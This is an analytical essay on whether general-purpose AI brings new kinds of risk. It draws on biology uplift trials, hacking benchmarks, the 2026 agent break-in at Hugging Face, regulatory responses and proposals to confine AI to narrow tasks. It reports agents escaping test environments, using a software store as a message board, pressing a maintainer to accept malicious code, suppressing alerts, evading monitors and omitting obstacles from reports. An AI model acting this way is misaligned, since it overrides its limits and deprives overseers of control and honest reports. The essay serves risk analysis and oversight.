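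Shared errors also mean that an applicant misjudged by one firm's model cannot rely on the next firm to correct the mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loans. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and good judges would have rejected them everywhere too. Two of Kim's co-authors, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, had argued in earlier work that applicants could benefit on average despite shared errors, because those who get offers have more choice of where to work.

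Common-mode failure is therefore more of an old risk. It easily passes the precedent test, and the old remedy, diversification, still partly works. Using narrow programs would reduce the risk only if they failed for different reasons, and programs built on the same language model might not.

### Joining harmless steps

Reading a supplier's email, updating the supplier's record and paying its invoice are each harmless on their own. But if the email is forged, doing all three sends the company's money to a thief. With narrow programs, somebody has to connect the email reader to the supplier records and the records to the bank, and an engineer can review each connection before it goes live. A general agent makes these connections as it works, possibly without anybody assessing the combined task.

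The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A system with n abilities can combine two or more of them in

2ⁿ − n − 1

ways, even without counting the order. That is 11 for four abilities and more than a million for 20. Most of these combinations are pointless or harmless, and testers of ordinary software don't try everything either. But approving each ability separately is clearly a poor substitute for assessing what a system may do with all of them.

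The main objection is that ordinary computers are general-purpose too. A fraudster could always use a spreadsheet, a mailing program and a web browser together, and no regulator assesses every use of a laptop. Geer and colleagues called computing a "force multiplier" that increases its users' power to do good or harm. They also noted that an attacker who understands a program well enough can make it do things its designers never intended.

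Splitting the abilities among several AI systems wouldn't stop such a person either. Zhang, Knight and colleagues warn in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that an adversary could combine several language models to get around each one's safeguards. If a person already has a harmful plan, putting all the abilities in one system mostly saves them time.

Putting many abilities in one system makes more difference if the system supplies the plan. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises New York Times interviews with experts who test chatbots for AI companies. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said that some answers combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google,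 OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

These accounts are worrying, but they are weak evidence about risk. Relman and Esvelt know enough to tell a useful answer from a plausible mistake, but a beginner may not. The accounts also don't compare the chatbot's answers with what the same person could have found through a search engine.

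The incidents of July 2026 are better evidence, because no person planned them. The agent in AISI's test used invented identities to press the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code. A program that only finds software weaknesses could not have carried on that correspondence, and a program that only writes letters would have had no malicious code to promote. Somebody would have had to decide to use the two together, whereas the agent combined these abilities without being asked.

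No earlier computer did this, as far as the record of accidents shows, so combining abilities is the strongest candidate of the three for a new kind of risk. The evidence is a few cases, all from hacking tests with the usual filters off. The risk would also be new only where the system devises the combination, since people have always combined tools themselves. Least privilege still helps, because an agent cannot combine steps it lacks the access to carry out.

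### What novices gained in a laboratory

A general system could also add risk by making its users more capable. The relevant measure is marginal risk, or what the system adds to what people could already do. Researchers have measured something close to this in biology with a randomised trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading language models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. Four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

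So few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists, who predicted 27% with models and 12% without. With the low success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

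Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials.

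Novices gained much more when they worked only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

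One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs practical skill that nobody can get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found another, which is that many participants used materials or methods that could not have worked. In one task, participants had to choose materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials, and according to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical step was therefore perhaps as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

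Rodriguez and colleagues blame some of these wrong choices on bad advice from the models, and say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, a separate SecureBio article, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard. Both articles give good reasons to expect a larger effect from newer models, but better advice does not guarantee that someone can complete an experiment. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with that year's models.

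Narrow systems can also have dangerous abilities in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. A small model trained on the right biological data can do this kind of work, but it is mainly useful to someone who already understands the subject. A general system can explain each step to a beginner and answer questions when something goes wrong. Breadth may therefore increase the number of people who can use an ability more than it improves the ability itself. For biology, the evidence does not yet show a new kind of risk or a measured increase in the old one.

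### Why hacking is different

In hacking, a model can do the work itself, so the user's lack of practical skill is less of an obstacle. By July 2026, models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Hacking is also one of the abilities that improved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Test results probably predict real use better in hacking than in biology, because a test server can run the same software as a real one, while answering a biology questionnaire involves no work with living cells.

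These results show what models can do, but not how much they add to what people could already do. To measure that, researchers could run a trial like Hong and colleagues', giving some beginners a language model and others only the internet, and count how many in each group got into a test network. Those without the model might do fairly well, because beginners have long downloaded attack programs that more skilled people wrote. The effect outside the laboratory would also depend on defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

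For now, hacking looks like an old risk that is probably growing. Beginners often don't know why a hacking program they downloaded has failed, but a language model can examine the error and write another version. We can't tell from ExploitGym scores how many more break-ins that would cause.

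## Can failures be noticed and corrected in time?

A growing risk is easier to accept if people learn from each failure before a worse one follows. Air travel became safe largely this way. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and all 35 people on board died. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed on 23 March, although nobody yet knew why the plane had crashed. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

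After the second crash, the Comets stayed on the ground. To imitate thousands of flights, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal split. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin. De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and engineers and regulators changed how they tested later ones.

This cycle of accident, investigation, repair and rule works only if somebody notices the failure, enough people and institutions survive to investigate it, investigators find the cause, and somebody acts on their findings before it happens again. The airline restarted flights in March 1954 without knowing the cause, and 21 people died as a result.

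Computing developed a similar cycle. After the Morris worm clogged the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies. Reporting security flaws, issuing patches and publishing warnings later became routine.

People are often slow to correct failures even in ordinary machines. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash, more than four months after the first. Kroll and colleagues quote a saying in aviation that checklists are "written in blood", because people often enforce a precaution only after a disaster. They add that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand. A slow response to AI failures is therefore weak evidence that AI's risks are different in kind.

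### How long companies took to notice

The known incidents of 2026 took anything from days to months to come to light.

| Incident | When it happened | When the AI company knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government |
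| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's test incidents | May | By September | September |

Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. According to Dubach's account of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible.

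OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords, and it became clear that both companies were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI had several chances to find out sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff linked it to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the store, and the next day staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents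 reached the internet by another route.

This was much like restarting the Comet flights in March 1954. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it could see, but it did not yet understand that its agents were working together to get round obstacles. It writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see why the message board mattered at the time.

Noticing a failure also doesn't stop it. The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what was happening came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of an underlying machine. One agent completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before staff began to intervene.

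In the attacks that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders spent a median of 11 days in a network before anyone detected them. Hugging Face did much better, removing the agents from its production systems two days after they arrived. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its agents, which is close to the median. In the Australian case it took between six and eleven weeks.

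The comparison is rough because Mandiant measures how long intruders go undiscovered in a victim's network, whereas OpenAI was running the intruders. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and written reasoning, which a victim never has, so nine days is less impressive than it looks. A median from hundreds of investigations is also more reliable than a figure from a handful of incidents. Neither figure includes intrusions that nobody has found.

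There are probably more such cases. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own count, not 80 confirmed attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These can't all be counts of the same thing, and many of the incidents may be trivial. But they suggest that companies are still discovering what their agents did months ago.

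### Pauses and a shelved model

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model behind the break-in. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still running. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted hacking evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI halted training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

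The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

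One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Users therefore went without the fix for months. In this case, AI agents made ordinary software safer by finding a flaw that attackers could have used.

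In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

It is unclear how much the delay helped. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. That is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI did not compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on it.

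### Inquiries and the California lawsuit

On 4 August, within weeks of the break-in, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

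California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled people about the safety of its work and created a public nuisance. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

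California also asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant. OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a fine of that size would hardly affect it. The court could count violations differently, however, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the fine.

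Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports that Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation on 18 November. It reportedly concerns OpenAI and other companies whose agents may have entered banks' networks. She had not decided whether to bring charges.

### Whether the ordinary cycle is working

On one interpretation, this is how engineers have always made dangerous technology safer. The break-in did limited damage, investigators found out how it happened, and OpenAI changed its systems and held back a product. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Investigators have blamed the same kind of culture for ordinary industrial accidents.

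OpenAI's leaders compare AI safeguards to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The comparison is less reassuring than they intend. Cars had been on American roads for about 70 years before the federal government required manufacturers to fit seat belts. A terrible number of people died in that time, but people could learn this slowly because no single crash could stop them from improving the next car.

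On the other interpretation, the correction depended too much on OpenAI's goodwill and on its still being able to turn the models off. OpenAI decided when to stop training and what would count as safe enough to resume. It announced on 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

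Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without its manufacturer's consent, and official investigators can take the flight recorders. AI companies face much weaker requirements. NPR notes that the safety agreement they signed at the White House is not binding. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its internal systems, but Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

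The two interpretations rest on mostly the same facts. The Hugging Face incident just about passes the recovery test, because people noticed it, contained it and traced it to its source. But a victim noticed it first, and OpenAI's repairs in early July did not prevent the next escape. The incident shows that the cycle can work on AI agents, but not that it will work when the company responsible is slower, less open or less willing to lose money. Lawsuits and binding rules could make correction less dependent on goodwill, though they usually take far longer than 11 days.

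### What would make recovery fail

Recovery fails outright if nobody can withdraw the system. In July the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them there, but it did not find the last version from the family until 29 July. Shutting down an agent also does not remove what it has left for others. The agents had left a signing key and some code in the software store, and on 19 July agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

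A company has no such control over a model that people have already downloaded, because it can't recall their copies. The danger is greater if agents keep themselves running on other people's machines. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he estimated the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a forecast, and the July agents did nothing like it.

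Ordinary software can also persist despite efforts to remove it. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later. A botnet of agents that kept devising new methods, as the July agents did, would be even harder to remove. An irreversible failure of this sort would be the first critical try that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

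Recovery could also fail if people depended on a system too much to switch it off. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about this, because they covered training and internal use rather than products that hospitals or banks relied on. Several American organisations had serious computer failures in November, including the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. The evidence pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, although the homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be to blame. These failures show how disruptive it is to lose ordinary systems, and losing AI agents that did the same work would be disruptive too.

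Governments may come to depend on AI companies financially before they depend on their technology. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The money has not stopped California from suing OpenAI, but ordering a long shutdown of either company would now be expensive for the state.

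The most worrying evidence is about whether models improve faster than people can investigate them. OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in quickly, 44 days after the attack ended and before the company's next major model. California did not file its suit until 126 days after the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. The inquiry into the Comet took about ten months, but no airline was flying a faster version of the plane in the meantime.

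Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. More investigators would help only if they can still see the failures. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

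AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit cites two further findings that OpenAI itself published. OpenAI found that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California has an interest in presenting these findings in the worst light, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

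AI can speed up investigations too. OpenAI's agents found holes in its defences in less than two weeks, and METR and Redwood could not have reviewed the records of the July attack without AI. If such tools improve as fast as the models they examine, investigators may be able to keep up. But they would then rely on AI systems to report honestly on other AI systems, and could miss a fault that both systems shared.

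## The case for keeping general systems out of some tasks

One precaution is to keep general AI systems out of tasks where people might not notice a failure in time or could not reverse it. The idea is much older than language models. People who think AI risks are ordinary can support it, and so can people who fear a new kind of hazard, though they would exclude different tasks.

### Weizenbaum's moral limit

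In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist but had no information about the subjects people raised with it. The software engineer David Parnas recalls in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that some users still believed they were talking to a person, and that others knew it was a machine but wanted to consult it anyway.

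In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers lack compassion and wisdom. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, from choosing, which takes judgement and so involves things like emotion that can't be reduced to numbers.

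This distinction is more useful than a ban on using general systems for anything important. A car's anti-lock brakes make life-and-death decisions many times a second, and few people would want those left to human judgment. But whether to pay a struggling supplier early, so that it can keep its staff, is a choice in Weizenbaum's sense, even if the amount is small.

He wrote that however intelligent computers became, theirs would be "an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History). His argument therefore applies even to a system that never makes a mistake, and no test result can refute it. Engineers also can't use it to identify which systems are dangerous.

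Weizenbaum offered two criteria for refusing an application, which the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes finds weaker than the general case for moral limits on science. The first was that the idea would disgust any civilised person. The second was that the application would clearly have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee, and his example was automatic speech recognition. Speech recognition now captions television for deaf people and makes recorded phone calls easier to search. Weizenbaum was right that its effects would be hard to foresee, but so are the effects of nearly every successful invention, so his second criterion excludes too much.

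The book's opponents still took its challenge seriously. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976) of Stanford wrote that even readers who already understood computers could use the book to "sharpen our moral criteria".

### Parnas on software that nobody can test

Parnas wanted to keep computers out of a task for a different reason, which concerned evidence. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative planned to track missiles and shoot them down in flight. The software to control it would have been the largest software project ever attempted. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons research. But on 28 June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the programme on computing, and explained why in eight short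 essays.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why missile defense software could not be trusted. Programmers would have to write it without knowing what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like. Parts of the computer network might be destroyed during the battle, and nobody could predict which. Engineers could not test the system under realistic conditions, because that would take a nuclear war. They also could not repair it in use. During the Vietnam War, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers, but a missile attack would be over within a couple of hours, leaving too little time for repairs.

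He thought this mattered so much because programmers make software reliable by trial and error. Companies release a program once testers find new errors rarely enough to satisfy managers, and users then find more. Mathematical proof could not replace this process, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody had a dependable specification against which to prove missile defence software correct.

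Other computer scientists objected that very large programs, such as those that ran telephone exchanges, worked well. But telephone companies could watch an exchange handle real calls and correct it. Parnas (1986) emphasised this difference in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, arguing that nobody could verify the missile-defence software by using it. A defence that nobody trusted would also fail in its purpose, since the United States would have to keep its nuclear deterrent.

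The missile-defence argument is about the task and would have applied to any program of the time. In 2017 Parnas objected to a method, the use of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but have no theory behind them. People can use a rule of thumb safely because most people will stop when it suggests something stupid, whereas a computer carries on. He counted machine learning as heuristic because a trained program may fail in unusual situations.

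He allowed two safe uses of heuristics. They can pick among acceptable answers or speed up a search that would reach the correct result anyway. For example, a language model could safely choose the order in which a clerk sees invoices, as long as the clerk sees them all.

Parnas also described a student's program from 1967 that appeared to understand drawings and questions about them. It failed repeatedly when Parnas, one of the examiners, tried it. The student's supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users". Companies that let an agent read email from strangers have the same problem, because some of those strangers may be antagonistic.

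Parnas (2018) went further in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, his slides for a talk in Montreal, and predicted that AI techniques would make software "even less trustworthy" than it already was. Some of his reasoning is less convincing now. In 2017 he wrote that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient, but nobody has since written a conventional program that can answer a supplier's letter as well as a language model can.

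The letters that followed show how narrow Parnas's claim was. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a letter to Communications of the ACM, Uri Kartoun pointed out that people had committed genocide with very simple technology, and asked for an equation to estimate the risk of AI. He also understood Parnas to fear that AI would make people superfluous. Parnas replied that he did not fear this. He said that his concern was untrustworthy programs, and that no formula could predict the risk of something nobody had defined. A later letter to the magazine quotes his February 2019 warning that a trained network "may fail unexpectedly" on data radically different from its training data.

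The best objection to Parnas came from W.B. Langdon, in a reply to another writer. Langdon wrote that nobody, not even the teams responsible, fully understands today's largest ordinary systems, which can exceed a billion lines of code. People still use them every day and benefit from them. Parnas wanted programs that somebody could show to be correct in any situation that might arise. By his own account most software does not meet that standard, so a company that followed it strictly would have to give up much more than AI.

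His arguments work better for ranking tasks. A general system is a poor choice for a task if a wrong answer would do serious harm and nobody can test the system realistically or repair it in use. He calls AI "harmless" in a personal assistant whose user will accept an irrelevant answer.

### What governments advise

Official advice in 2025 came close to this ranking. In the British article that explained why prompt injection is hard to fix, David C wrote that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). He leaves each organisation to judge how much risk it can tolerate, but suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

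*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives firmer advice about the computers that control physical equipment in factories, power stations and waterworks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

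The agencies accept some uses of AI in industry. They describe a plant's systems as a hierarchy, with sensors and valves at the bottom and office computers at the top. Small predictive models typically run near the machinery, where they might detect that a generator is starting to fail. Language models are typically used in the office, on data copied out of the plant. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI system so that it needs no permanent connection into the control network. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

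Operators should first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. NIST's 2023 framework likewise makes everyone involved responsible for deciding whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. Neither this advice nor the framework is binding, but a plant owner who ignored them would have to explain why after an accident.

Governments have been clearest about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. Both are policy statements that no inspections verify, and a later administration can replace a posture review.

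Even if humans control the launch decision, AI may still be used in the systems that inform it. NORAD officers in 1979 could recognise the false alarm because they had separate satellites and radars to check. If one AI system summarised the data from all the sensors, an officer might still make the decision but have no separate evidence to check the summary against.

### What each view would exclude

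On the continuity view, how much power a system has matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor would give fast control of a reactor to a narrow tool, but their approach would let a general agent handle payments once it had done well in a minor role with firm limits. People who think trained models defeat the old safety methods would look at what the agent reads. They would keep it away from the bank login as long as strangers can email it, however good its record. Khlaaf's argument that nobody can assess a system's safety without a defined use would also lead them to exclude an unrestricted general model from medical devices.

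People who regard goal-pursuing systems as a new hazard would worry less about the industry than about how much room a task leaves for planning. A language model asked a single question in a hospital has little room to plan, while one told to raise profits by the end of the year, with access to passwords and the company's logs, has a great deal. They would also keep general systems out of some work that other people consider harmless. AI research inside an AI company injures no patients and moves no money, but it could give a system influence over its successors and the tools that monitor them.

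Weizenbaum's list would also be different, because he would have objected to an automated psychotherapist even if it never harmed a patient. All these positions rule out automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They differ most on ordinary office work, where the harm is smaller and the savings are large.

### Narrow services and systems without goals

We would lose less by excluding general agents if other designs could do the same work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might translate text and another test a design. He argued that together they could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services, without any one system pursuing a broad goal.

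The industry has mostly built general models instead. A single language model is now used for translation, programming and customer service, because developers found it easier to train one broad model than many narrow ones. Separate services built on that model may share its faults. Something also has to connect the services, and if another AI system does that, the combination begins to resemble the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

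In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and several co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but take no actions and pursue no goals. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to monitor AI agents. Before an agent paid an invoice, for instance, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the money would go to a thief, and an ordinary program could block the payment if that chance was above 1%.

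*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a guard would have to be as capable as the agent it watches, in which case it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that the company needs an agent to write the emails and make the transfers, which the Scientist AI would not do. More practically, a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that queries the predictor for the action most likely to bring in more money, carries out that action, and repeats. The safety of the design would then depend on who had access to it.

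Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face made a simpler proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They graded systems by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, models choose tools or decide when to continue, and at the highest, a model writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. They argued that the risks to people grow at each level, and wanted developers to stop before the last one. Agents that had gone well past their limits carried out the break-in at Hugging Face the following year. The break-in also showed a weakness in the proposal, which covers what developers intend to build but not agents that escape their restrictions. OpenAI had not meant these agents to have that much freedom.

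A company can also use a general system to write a narrow program, and then run only that program. For example, a language model could write a program that matches invoices to orders, and a programmer could read it and test it on last year's invoices before the company started using it. The program would treat the same invoice the same way every time, and a fraudster could not give it instructions in an email because no language model would be reading the email.

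This approach became much more practical as models improved at programming. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs that AI agents wrote failed on an average of 387 cases in a million, a rate that is low for payroll software but alarming for a missile interceptor. Formal proofs, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's agents formalised in 2026, are an even better kind of output because a small checking program can verify every step. People don't have to trust the agents and only have to confirm that the proved statement is the theorem they wanted.

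Few business tasks have such a checker, and the specification remains a weak point. Parnas wrote in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a more convenient language, and that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in code. For example, a program built from an out-of-date procedure will consistently enforce the wrong approval limit.

David C recommends that developers use a design that falls between a fixed program and an agent that chooses its own actions. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, have one model read only the user's request and write a short program to carry it out. A separate model, which cannot use any tools, reads a stranger's document. It can still get a figure wrong, but it can't start a new action. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse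 to send money to an account number that arrived by email. In their tests, this design completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

### The objections

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restricted systems will lose to agents in competition. A tool that only makes recommendations has to wait for a person to act on them, so a rival who removes the person will act sooner and pay fewer salaries. Agents may also become better at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run, and learn from the results.

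The rapid spread of agents since then supports him. But speed matters much less in some jobs than in others. A trader who waits a minute for approval may lose the deal, while a company with 30 days to pay an invoice loses nothing by waiting that long. Rules that bind every competitor also reduce the pressure to automate. Airlines could save money by flying large passenger jets with a single pilot, but regulators require two. It is much harder to get countries to agree on such rules, so the objection is strongest for military uses and for AI research itself.

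Narrow systems also fail on exceptions, which was the reason for considering an agent. Parnas suggested changing the problem. He described a laboratory that tried to build a robot to fetch tools for workers on an assembly line. The robot could not find the right tool in a heap, so the designers had workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it away and recorded where it was. Similarly, he argued that because most documents begin as text on a computer, it is better to pass on that text than to have a machine read a picture of it. A company can ask suppliers for electronic invoices with an order number in a fixed place, and many of its exceptions will disappear. Small suppliers may find this a burden, though, and a standard invoice format won't resolve disputes about damaged goods.

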